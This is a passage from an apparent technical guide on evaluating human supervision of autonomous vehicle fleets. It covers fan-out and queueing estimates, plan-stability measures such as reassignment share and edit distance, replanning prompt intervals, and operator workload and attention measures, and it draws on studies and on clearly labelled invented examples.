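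Real interactions are less regular. Suppose one interaction in the four-vehicle example takes five minutes instead of two. The next three vehicles then each wait three minutes. A shorter interaction later does not make up for this delay, because the operator finishes before another vehicle needs help. Vehicles can therefore spend a lot of time waiting even if the average interaction still takes two minutes.

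Queueing theory gives an idea of how much. Assume that neglect and interaction times vary at random around their averages (with an exponential distribution, which has many short times and a few long ones) and that the operator helps vehicles in the order they ask. For *N* vehicles, with *r* = IT/NT, the share of time in which the operator is idle is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*!/(*N* − *k*)!] *r*^*k*, summed over *k* from 0 to *N*

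and the average wait is *N* × IT/(1 − P₀) − NT − IT. The table applies this to the invented vehicle, with its neglect time of 6 minutes and interaction time of 2.

| Vehicles (invented) | Operator idle | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.5 minutes | 3.4 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.2 minutes | 2.9 |
| 4 | 21% | 2.1 minutes | 2.5 |

With four vehicles, the average wait is longer than the average interaction, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. The wait also depends on the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four should be checked before it is used to estimate capacity for a different number. Here the estimated capacity roughly matches the number of vehicles when there are three.

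### Thresholds, mixed fleets and shared tasks

Fan-out depends on the threshold for acceptable performance, which the evaluator chooses. If the invented vehicle drops below 80% of its full performance after 6 minutes and below 60% after 10, lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% raises fan-out from 4 to 6, provided interaction time stays at 2 minutes. In practice, a vehicle that has drifted further off course may also take longer to correct. Whetten and colleagues add that operators rarely step in exactly when performance reaches the threshold or stop helping as soon as it is good enough.

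Progress at a given moment can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end and will have to back out. Its speed puts it above the threshold, even though it should be rated below it for the mission as a whole.

The formula also assumes similar vehicles. For a mixed fleet, the evaluator can add up the share of attention that each vehicle needs. Two of the invented vehicles need 25% each, and a third vehicle with neglect and interaction times of 2 minutes each needs 50%, so the three fill the operator's time. This sum leaves out the time spent switching between different kinds of task. Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator supervising various fleets and found that a mixed fleet could improve performance if it kept the operator less busy.

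Fan-out does not show whether the mission goes well with that number of vehicles. Nehme and Cummings describe an earlier model, by Cummings and others, for finding the range of fleet sizes with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of missed targets plus the cost of running the aircraft. An operator with too few aircraft misses targets, while a fleet that is too large costs more than it is worth.

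A further assumption is that there is always useful work for another vehicle. Whetten and colleagues tested this with 48 people in their bomb-disposal exercise, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. In the version with bombs only, people working alone actively controlled an average of 3.47 robots, while people in pairs controlled 2.19 each. In the version that also had mines, people working alone found an average of 28 mines and pairs found 30.5 between them, only 9% more. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once those were gone the rest were harder to find.

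Whetten and colleagues conclude that fan-out can fall without performance falling. This holds for the pairs' totals, but the number of mines found per operator fell by almost half. In the version with mines, each member of a pair also reported less mental work and answered 42% more of the commander's questions than people working alone. Tasks per operator-hour would not reflect the extra answers unless the evaluator counted them as tasks.

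### Output per operator in FleetScape

An experiment in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of output per operator at three fleet sizes. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated aircraft inspecting five buildings. They wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional miniature of the site, and they could leave an aircraft to fly itself, change its route or fly it by hand. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 aircraft, for seven minutes at each fleet size, and tried to cover as many of 532 inspection points as possible while keeping the fleet safe.

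Xu and colleagues report the average number of points per aircraft. The next three rows of the table can be calculated from that average, the fleet size and the seven-minute limit.

| | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points covered per aircraft | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered per operator | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Points per operator-minute | 28 | 55 | 69 |
| Share of all points covered | 37% | 72% | 91% |
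| Awareness of aircraft status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Output per operator was highest with 15 aircraft, while output per aircraft was highest with 5. Going from 5 to 10 aircraft added 184 points, but going from 10 to 15 added only about 100. Xu and colleagues link the lower output per aircraft to a change in how the pilots worked. Pilots improved routes when they had small fleets but mostly reacted to alerts when they had large ones.

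Part of the decline may have occurred simply because some aircraft had little left to inspect. With 15 aircraft, the pilots covered 91% of the available points. Repeating the test with more buildings would help show whether the pilots or the number of available points set the limit.

The pilots' awareness of aircraft status fell most between 5 and 10 aircraft, where output per aircraft hardly changed. All these differences are tentative because only six pilots took part.

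Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used timings from three trial pilots to estimate a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper limit because delays and unreliable signals would make real interactions longer and more frequent. The estimate also depends on how many problems the researchers built into the simulation. They planned for each aircraft to lose its satellite positioning an average of 0.4 times per seven-minute session. Doubling that rate alone would lower the estimated fan-out to about 7.7.

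### Why a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles does not work

Research for regulators has not produced a single permitted number of vehicles per operator. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) is the final report of project A26 by ASSURE, a research alliance that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsors. The project examined what the agency would need to know before relaxing its ban on one person operating several aircraft. The report concludes that the level of autonomy determines how many people an operation needs.

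The researchers modelled two jobs. In one, a supervisor in a control room watches up to 100 delivery aircraft, each on a separate task. In the other, a supervisor outdoors directs up to 11 aircraft that work together to light controlled fires along a ridge and watch how they spread. In the model, the fire supervisor was often overloaded with only four aircraft. The researchers suspect, from experience in the field, that this prediction is too pessimistic.

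The project tested computer models of supervisors, not people, so neither result can be treated as a safe limit. In 2021 ASSURE dropped a planned experiment with human participants and did more modelling instead. The project's literature review that year had found too little data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 aircraft to show how workload grows with the number of aircraft, so the researchers had to assume a relationship. The delivery model also covers only the cruise to the delivery site and back, not take-off or the delivery itself.

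A measure of tasks per operator-hour should also include the time of other staff who help. In the delivery model's best case, the supervisor hands any aircraft with a problem to a specialist. Industry experts told the project to expect about one unexpected event per aircraft per week, or about 14 a day for 100 aircraft. If the supervisor passes these on, the count of 100 aircraft per operator leaves out the specialist's time.

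According to Commercial UAV News, the NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations, formerly called the m:N Working Group (for *m* operators and *N* aircraft), has also moved away from a single ratio. NASA's report on the group's July 2025 meeting lists a session on the "effects (or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload and situation awareness, so the group does not assume that more aircraft mean more work.

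Workload can also change during a flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) reports that operators may need to hand aircraft to one another for take-off or landing, after a mechanical failure, or when the airspace becomes more crowded. One of the group's subgroups is developing measures of workload, system performance and safety for approving such operations. An operator who can supervise ten aircraft in cruise may not be able to land them all at once, so until those measures exist, an evaluator who reports a fan-out should also state the phase of flight, the level of automation and the number of other people helping.

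## Measuring how stable the plans are

In the invented log, the planner issued 40 plans in run A and 12 in run B. These totals measure how often the planner revised its plan, but not how much each new plan differed from the last. A revision might move anywhere from none to all of the open tasks to other vehicles.

Researchers use the word "stability" for several things that need separate measurements:

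- Plan change is how much a plan differs from the one before it. The log of a single run is enough to measure it.
- Run-to-run variation is how much the plans or results differ when an evaluator repeats the same mission.
- Coordination stability is how steadily the operator and planner work together over the course of a mission.

"Stable" has yet another meaning in queueing research. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) explains that a system is stable in that field if its backlog of work does not grow without limit. A planner could be stable in this sense and still reassign every task once a minute.

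An evaluator can measure run-to-run variation by flying each version of the invented mission five times, with the same tasks appearing at the same moments. If version A completes 18, 14, 21, 16 and 21 tasks, and version B completes 15, 15, 14, 16 and 15, the averages are 18 and 15, and the standard deviations are 3.1 and 0.7. Version A completes more tasks on average, but its results are harder to predict. The evaluator can then feed the planner the same recorded inputs several times without an operator. If the plans still differ, the planner is at least partly responsible for the variation.

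An evaluator can measure coordination stability by tracking how long the operator takes to decide on each new plan. In the invented extract from run A, the operator accepted a plan 20 seconds after it appeared. Suppose the typical time stays near 20 seconds for half an hour, rises to 60 seconds for the next ten minutes, and then returns to 20. An average for the whole hour would hide the slower period. The operator may have slowed down to deal with a vehicle in trouble, so the slowdown is not necessarily a fault. The evaluator should check what happened in those ten minutes and how soon the operator returned to the usual pace.

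### Counting reassigned tasks

The simplest measure of plan change is the share of open tasks that a revision gives to a different vehicle:

*R* = open tasks reassigned ÷ all open tasks in the new plan

The first plan of a run is not a revision, so run A has 39 revisions and run B has 11.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 39 | 11 |
| Open tasks in each plan | 8 | 8 |
| Tasks reassigned at each revision | 2 | 3 |
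| Share reassigned per revision (*R*) | 25% | 37.5% |
| Reassignments per hour | 78 | 33 |
| Average time between reassignments | 46 seconds | 109 seconds |

Run B is less stable per revision, but run A has more than twice as many changes per hour. The per-revision figure suits questions about a single new plan, such as how much an operator has to check before accepting it. The hourly figure suits questions about the total disruption to the operator, the vehicles and anyone else who relies on the plan.

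Someone preparing a vehicle for its next site needs to know how long an assignment is likely to last. If every open task is equally likely to move at each revision, the chance that a task does not move through *n* revisions is (1 − *R*)^*n*. Ten minutes contain about 6.5 revisions in run A and 1.8 in run B, so the chance that an assignment lasts ten minutes is about 15% in run A and 42% in run B. The planner may keep moving the same few tasks, so it is better to measure the chance from the log when the log is long enough.

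The figure per revision also depends on the time between revisions. More can happen in the five minutes between run B's plans than in the minute and a half between run A's. An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by using the plans in force at fixed times, such as every five minutes. If the planner in run A moves a task from vehicle 2 to vehicle 3 and back between two of those times, the log contains two reassignments but the five-minute comparison shows none. A large gap between the two counts means the planner often reversed or replaced its own decisions.

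Two choices in the calculation can change the result. The first is whether to count tasks that have just appeared. These have no earlier vehicle, so the formula above treats them as unchanged. If two of the eight open tasks are new and the planner reassigns three of the others, *R* is 3/8, or 37.5%. Leaving out the new tasks gives 3/6, or 50%. The second choice is whether to compare proposed plans or those that took effect. Proposals describe the planner's behaviour, but a proposal that the operator rejects does not redirect any vehicles.

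### Changes of order and timing

A plan can change a lot without moving any task to another vehicle. Suppose vehicle 2 was going to visit sites 3, 7, 9 and 12 in that order, and the new plan sends it to 9, 3, 7 and 12. *R* is zero because every task stays with the same vehicle, but vehicle 2 now has to set off in a different direction.

Edit distance measures this kind of change as the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. Here the distance is 2, because site 9 is inserted at the front and deleted from its old position. Comparing the lists position by position would give three differences, although only one visit has moved.

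A computer can find the distance by comparing ever longer parts of the two lists. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* items of the old list and the first *j* items of the new one. Turning a list of *i* items into an empty list takes *i* deletions, and building a list of *j* items from nothing takes *j* insertions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three options:

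*D*(*i*, *j*) = min[*D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*]

The options are to delete an item, insert one, or match the two latest items. Matching adds *c* to the distance, where *c* is 0 if the items are the same and 1 if they differ. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer list gives a score between 0 and 1. For vehicle 2, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

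For a whole fleet, the evaluator adds up the edit distances for all the vehicles. Moving one task to another vehicle then counts as two edits, a deletion from one route and an insertion into the other. Swapping two tasks between vehicles also counts as only two edits, one replacement in each route, if each task takes the other's position. The evaluator should therefore report the number of reassigned tasks along with the edit distance. Before comparing two plans, the evaluator should also remove any tasks completed between them, or normal progress will look like a change of plan.

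Neither measure detects a delay. If a vehicle keeps the same sites in the same order but reaches them all 15 minutes later, both *R* and the edit distance are zero. If other people depend on arrival times, the evaluator can also measure the average change in planned time per task.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

When events make a plan unworkable, the software can build a new one from scratch or repair the existing one. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared these approaches and found that their repair method produced plans more efficiently and kept them more stable. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they borrowed the word "stability" from control theory and used it to mean how similar the new plan is to the old one.

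Similarity between the old and new plans matters most when someone has already checked the old plan or started to act on it. If a repair changes two of the eight assignments an operator has approved, the operator can review just those two. However, planning from scratch may produce a much better plan that a repair would miss, so an evaluator comparing the two approaches should also measure how well the resulting plans perform.

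Recent planners for teams of robots penalize changes to the plan. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) describes a planner that tries to finish the work quickly while keeping assignments and times close to the original plan. The planner cannot alter tasks that are complete or under way.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) measures "assignment churn", the total change in assignments between two consecutive solutions. The planner adds a penalty of λ times the churn to the objective it minimizes, so a higher λ discourages changes more strongly. Because the penalty uses the absolute size of each change, the planner tends to alter only the few assignments that a fault affects. A penalty on squared changes would tend to spread small adjustments over many robots.

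Suppose a new plan would save 5 minutes of flying but change three assignments. If λ is 1 minute per change, the planner adopts the new plan, because the saving exceeds the total penalty of 3 minutes. If λ is 2 minutes per change, the penalty is 6 minutes and the planner keeps the old plan. An evaluator comparing planners should record settings like λ, because a high penalty makes a planner score well for stability even if it keeps plans it should replace.

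### How often to prompt the operator

Operators spend time on every revision they have to look at, even one that changes little. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how the rate of replanning affects operators and the vehicles they supervise. They used the simulator described earlier, in which one operator supervises four vehicles.

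*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes sessions in which 31 people each flew three ten-minute missions after about 30 minutes of training. A flashing button and a sound prompted them to consider a new plan every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 seconds in another and every 120 seconds in a third, or about 20, 13 and 5 times per mission. The order of the missions varied between participants. The planner could typically find a better plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held new plans back until the next prompt was due. Operators could also open the planning screen at any time.

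Rapid replanning increased the operators' workload, measured by the share of time they were busy, and worsened the whole system's performance. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the participants were also frustrated with the planner. Some said they did not always understand what it was doing, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

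Only 9 of the 31 operators consistently followed the prompts to consider new plans at the intended intervals, while the other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine performed significantly better and had a lower workload. They changed about a third of the schedules the planner proposed. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and prevented the vehicles from working at full capacity.

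This does not prove that following the prompts caused the better results. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, and participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Skill with games might explain both why the nine cooperated with the planner and why they scored better. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to follow the prompts and others to replan when they chose.

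Few operators followed the prompts, which also affects what the intervals between prompts mean. For an operator who ignores the prompts, a shorter interval brings more interruptions but not necessarily more changes of plan. A log should therefore record prompts, visits to the planning screen and accepted plans as separate events.

### When operators choose the interval

*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up experiment in which 29 people with some experience of the simulator each flew three 15-minute missions. The prompts again started at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but this time operators could turn a dial to any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off.

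Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but its starting value still influenced what they chose. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120.

Operators found the fewest targets and spent the least time tracking them in missions that started with 30-second prompts. They destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds. The average time between visits to the planning screen did not differ significantly between the starting intervals (p = 0.466), so more frequent replanning does not readily explain the worse results at 30 seconds. Perhaps the extra prompts distracted people from other work, although the experiment did not test this. The average interval that operators set did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

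Workload did not differ significantly between starting intervals, unlike in the experiment with fixed prompts. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to keep their workload manageable.

The best replanning rate also depends on the mission's goal. Maere, Clare and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. Choosing a single best rate therefore requires deciding how much tracking time a destroyed target is worth.

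### Guiding a decentralized planner

The simulator's planner is decentralized. The operator approves the list of tasks, but the vehicles' planning software determines which vehicle does each one. Because this software runs once a second, the vehicles could exchange tasks several times in two minutes while the approved list stays the same. Comparing the approved lists shows what the operator has to review, but measuring how often vehicles change course requires the task assignments held on board.

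To find out what human guidance added, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine operators who followed the prompts with one person playing a perfectly obedient operator. In 27 missions, nine at each interval, this person accepted every proposed plan almost at once and never created a search task.

| Result | Nine collaborating operators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with 30- and 45-second prompts; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
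| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Time targets were tracked | No detectable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped most with deciding where and when to search. Tracking depends on rapid calculations, and the planner already did it well. The collaborating operators were busy for 44% of the mission on average, so the guidance did not overload them.

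The comparison probably overstates how much a typical operator would help, because it leaves out the 22 participants who performed worse. The obedient operator differed both in accepting every plan and in adding no searches, so the results cannot separate the benefit of changing the planner's schedules from the benefit of sending vehicles to new areas.

With the obedient operator, the vehicles searched more area as the interval grew longer. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer intervals left more time for searching, because vehicles search when they have no other tasks, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan. The number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ significantly between intervals, but a longer delay might matter more in a mission with urgent tasks.

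The evidence on prompt intervals is weaker for the nine collaborators. They searched less area and found fewer targets with 30-second prompts than with 120-second prompts (p = 0.002 and p = 0.046), but the overall tests, which also included the obedient operator's missions, showed no significant effect of the interval on either measure. Neither this study nor the follow-up measured how many tasks each new plan reassigned, so their results are more about the timing of prompts and replanning than about how much the plans changed.

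### Needed and needless revisions

A measure of plan change cannot show whether a plan stayed the same because nothing happened that called for a new one or because the planner missed something important. The MICA control systems described earlier sometimes replanned needlessly and sometimes failed to replan when they should have.

To separate them, an evaluator can compare the plans with a record of events:

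1. Before the test, list the events that should lead to a new plan, such as a vehicle breaking down or an urgent task appearing, and set a time limit for responding to each.
2. Match each revision to the event that triggered it, and note any listed event that did not lead to a suitable revision in time.
3. For the remaining revisions, estimate what would have happened under the old plan. If the old plan still worked and the new one improved on it by less than a margin set in advance, count the revision as needless.

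The next table shows an invented result of this check, in which each revision answers at most one event.

| Invented log | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that called for a new plan | 10 | 10 |
| Events answered in time | 9 | 6 |
| Events missed or answered late | 1 | 4 |
| Other revisions that brought a worthwhile gain | 6 | 2 |
| Needless revisions | 24 | 3 |

About 62% of run A's revisions were needless, compared with 27% of run B's. But run B missed four of the ten events that mattered, so its stability came partly from failing to respond. The number of changes per hour favors run B because it doesn't account for these misses.

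Timing explains some of this difference. If events occur at random and the planner revises at regular intervals, the average wait between an event and the next plan is half an interval, or about 45 seconds in run A and two and a half minutes in run B. A planner can avoid this wait by also revising when something important happens. The planner in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* revises whenever a robot's health status changes, and otherwise updates the assignments at a slow, regular rate.

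Requiring a new plan to beat the current one by a minimum margin can reduce needless revisions. In the version of the simulator that Cummings and colleagues describe, the button normally lights up only when a new plan is expected to perform at least 10% better than the current one. Without such a margin, they note, a planner will count even a 1% gain as an improvement, whereas an operator may consider the existing plan good enough. The margin should not apply to safety, because a plan that keeps a vehicle out of danger may not complete more tasks.

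Some revisions look needless only in hindsight. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) describes a search robot that runs into debris. While the robot looks for another route, the planner gradually lowers its estimate of the chance that the robot can finish the task alone. At regular intervals, the planner compares keeping the current assignments with moving a debris-clearing robot closer. The search robot needs the other robot only if it finds no way round in the time allowed.

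Moving the second robot closer may therefore have been sensible even if the first one later escapes. The evaluator should judge the revision by what the planner could have known at the time, so the log needs to include the sensor reports and estimates behind each plan as well as the final outcome.

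## Measuring how engaged the operator is

In the invented log, the operator was busy for 42 of the 60 minutes in run A and 24 in run B. Utilization, the share of mission time spent busy, was therefore 70% in run A and 40% in run B. Engagement is broader than utilization because it also includes what the operator pays attention to. Evaluators can measure engagement with activity logs, signs of attention such as gaze and response times, operators' own ratings, and physiological signals such as heart rate.

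### Activity logs

To calculate busy time, the evaluator takes the start and end times of every operator input and merges any inputs that overlap. An operator who spends 20 seconds reviewing a plan and answers a message during 5 of those seconds has been busy for 20 seconds, not 25.

An average for the whole mission can hide short periods of overload. Suppose the operator in run A was busy for 7 minutes out of every 10, so utilization was 70%. In run B, the operator was busy for 2 minutes in each of four ten-minute periods, 6 minutes in another, and all 10 minutes in the period when two vehicles broke down. Average utilization in run B was only 40%, but it reached 100% during the breakdowns, higher than in any ten-minute period of run A.

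Operators also create work for themselves. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people supervising unmanned vehicles with an automated planner during long missions that required little of them. Although the required work varied, operators tended towards a similar total utilization, well above what the mission needed. An evaluator should therefore report required and total utilization separately. If the mission in run B needed only 15 minutes of input, required utilization was 25%, and the operator's other 9 busy minutes were voluntary.

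The intervention rate is the number of times per hour that the operator changes or stops what the automation is doing. Accepting a plan adds to busy time but is not an intervention. If the rate is lower in one run than in another, the automation may have needed less help, or the operator may not have been paying attention.

Utilization has the same problem. The operator in run A may have spent several minutes perfecting one vehicle's route while another drifted off course. The operator in run B may have spent the other 36 minutes watching the map closely or looking at a phone. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, point out that there are no response times or errors to measure during quiet periods, such as a long flight to a target. An operator who stops checking the screens then could miss a message about an important target.

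### Gaze and response times

An eye tracker records where on the screen the operator is looking. The evaluator divides the screen into areas, such as the map and the message window, and measures how often and how long the operator looks at each one.

It is more informative to check whether the operator looked at the right area when something happened. Suppose ten events in each run called for a new plan, and the operator looked at the affected vehicle within ten seconds in 6 of them in run A and 9 in run B. The operator in run B, though less busy, would then have been more attentive to the events that mattered.

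People can look straight at a display and still miss a change, so the evaluator also needs to measure the time from each event to the operator's first suitable action, and to count missed events separately. If an operator responds to three events in 5, 8 and 11 seconds and misses two others, the average of 8 seconds looks good but leaves out the 40% of events that got no response.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used gaze to decide when an operator needed help. Twenty-five participants, mainly students with military training, each commanded two simulated missions to protect a convoy with three unmanned aircraft. In one mission, the display gave a visual warning if the participant failed to notice an important change within three seconds. The other mission had no such warnings. Two participants' results from the mission with warnings were unusable because the eye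 tracker could not be calibrated.

Participants scored higher with the warnings (p = 0.013) on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and reports of late air strikes. However, the improvement appeared only among people who had the warnings in their second mission (p < 0.001). Those who had them in their first mission scored about the same in both (p = 0.770). Practice may explain this. If the warnings and practice from the first mission raised scores by similar amounts, the two gains would add up for people who had the warnings second and cancel out for those who had them first. Jei and colleagues also suggest that people may use the warnings better once they know the task.

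The warnings had no significant effect on how soon participants made their first decision after an interruption. The clearest change in gaze was in the time participants spent looking at the convoy's health bar, which had a 31% lower median with the warnings (p = 0.046). Jei and colleagues suggest that people checked the bar more without the warnings because the convoy was taking more damage. Looking at the bar for longer can therefore be a sign that the mission is going badly. The result is tentative because only two of the 16 gaze comparisons were significant, both for the health bar.

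### Workload ratings

The NASA Task Load Index is a widely used workload questionnaire that operators usually complete after a mission. The operator rates six aspects of the work, then picks the aspect that contributed more to the workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. An aspect's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. The next table shows invented answers for the operator in run A.

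| Aspect (invented answers) | Rating (0 to 100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990/15 = 66. Some evaluators use the unweighted average of the ratings instead, which here is 52, so evaluators should state which method they used.

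A workload score does not measure engagement directly. An operator may report a low workload because the automation is doing well or because the operator has stopped trying. The score also covers the whole mission, so it cannot show when the workload was high.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used the index to compare how eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. In each trial, participants monitored one of the two while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They had to report how many vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order. They got their information from screens, from a vest that vibrated to indicate direction, or from both. The two vehicle types and three display options made six conditions, and each person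 completed three trials in each.

Average workload was about 18% higher for the aircraft than for the ground vehicle (p < 0.001). Hazards could approach the aircraft from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions around the ground vehicle. The choice of screens, a vest or both had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.460), although a study of 18 people could easily miss a small one.

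Participants rated their situation awareness higher when they had the vest, with or without the screens, than when they had only the screens. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the questionnaire they used is more closely related to confidence than to what people actually know. The study did not include the accuracy of participants' hazard reports among its outcomes, so it does not show that they noticed more with the vest.

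Ratings can also depend on what the operator was doing just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed people seven-second clips of simulated aircraft flying in a group. One aircraft disappeared partway through each clip. Afterwards, participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers ran two online studies:

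- In the first, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 aircraft, and the size of the group stayed the same or changed by two between clips.
- In the second, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24, and the size stayed the same or changed by between 4 and 16.

After small increases in the number of aircraft, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the previous clip had the same number. After small decreases, they tended to rate it the same or higher. Accuracy showed no clear pattern for changes of two or four aircraft. For changes of eight, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

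Hunt and colleagues conclude that some workload carries over after a small decrease, while a large change resets it. They base this on graphs and report no significance tests. They also say the results support their third hypothesis, but that hypothesis originally predicted that workload would differ more after larger changes, and it differed less. People may instead have based each rating on their previous one and reconsidered only when the group looked very different. Evaluators who ask for ratings during a mission should record how demanding the preceding minutes were to check for such effects.

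### Physiological signals

Physiological sensors can record continuously, even when the operator has nothing to do. Sibley and colleagues describe several useful signals:

- Pupils widen as mental effort increases.
- The variation in time between heartbeats is related to mental stress.
- The frequency and length of blinks, and how much of the time the eyes are closed, indicate fatigue.

These signals can have more than one cause. For example, a brighter screen can change pupil size without any change in effort. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 volunteers directed a group of robots while sensors recorded the volunteers' heart rate and skin response. Both signals rose when something the robots needed was unavailable and the volunteers had to send them to find an alternative. Both were steadier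 when the robots could start a task at once with little help. The researchers interpret the rise as stress. A steady heart rate would not show whether a volunteer was calmly watching the robots or ignoring them.

Researchers can check whether a signal tracks workload by deliberately changing the workload. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), 64 people each worked on a simulated supervision task for 52.5 minutes. The workload changed every 7.5 minutes between too low, normal and too high, in an order that included each possible change once. Participants wore several sensors, including an eye tracker. The workload values treated as correct at each moment came from a computer model of the tasks, so software trained on them also learns any errors in the model's estimates.

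### One commander and 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two commanders during a DARPA field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The commanders mostly took turns, each directing a large group of small ground vehicles and aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days of data collection, the group had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

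The commander mostly launched plans prepared in advance and gave groups orders, such as to inspect a building, while software could choose the vehicles. Other people watched for safety problems and changed batteries.

The researchers estimated each commander's workload in five steps:

1. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured background noise.
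2. Software summarized the average, variation and trend of each signal over 30 seconds.
3. Neural networks, a type of software that learns patterns from examples, used these summaries to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload.
4. The researchers added a typical value for visual workload from a computer model, because the commander could not wear their eye tracker with the headset.
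5. They scaled the total to a range of 0 to 100 and produced a new estimate every five seconds. They counted 25 or below as underload and 60 or above as overload.

The scaling formula is:

Workload = 100 × (measured parts + modelled parts) / 70.4

The modelled value can determine whether an estimate counts as overload. In an invented example where the measured parts add up to 30, a modelled visual value of 10 gives a workload of 57, which is normal, but a value of 13 gives 61, which is overload.

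The commanders were overloaded in about 390 of 12,181 estimates (3.2%), or roughly half an hour in total. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the estimates crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time.

The 3.2% figure is less precise than it looks. The noise meter often failed, and even in the five shifts with usable readings, it recorded only 21.9% of the expected data. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. They had also trained the neural networks on a different task, a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. As a separate check, the commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

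Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the study does not show that a newly trained operator could do the same. It also estimated how hard the commanders were working but did not measure whether they noticed the vehicles that needed their attention.

### Too little to do

Sibley and colleagues observe that most supervisory control experiments keep people constantly busy, often with six or seven tasks a minute. These experiments provide plenty of data but do not show what happens during a long, quiet mission.

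Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, describe four-hour simulated missions that required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants monitored four unmanned aircraft and chose areas for them to search, according to MIT News. The researchers filmed the participants and classified their attention as directed at the mission, divided between the mission and something else, or distracted.

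Participants spent almost half the time distracted. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best, despite being distracted for almost a third of the mission. He switched his attention back and forth, giving the planner just enough to help it when necessary. Most of the other top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. However, one participant's success does not show that the same strategy would work for others, or that he would not have done better with less distraction.

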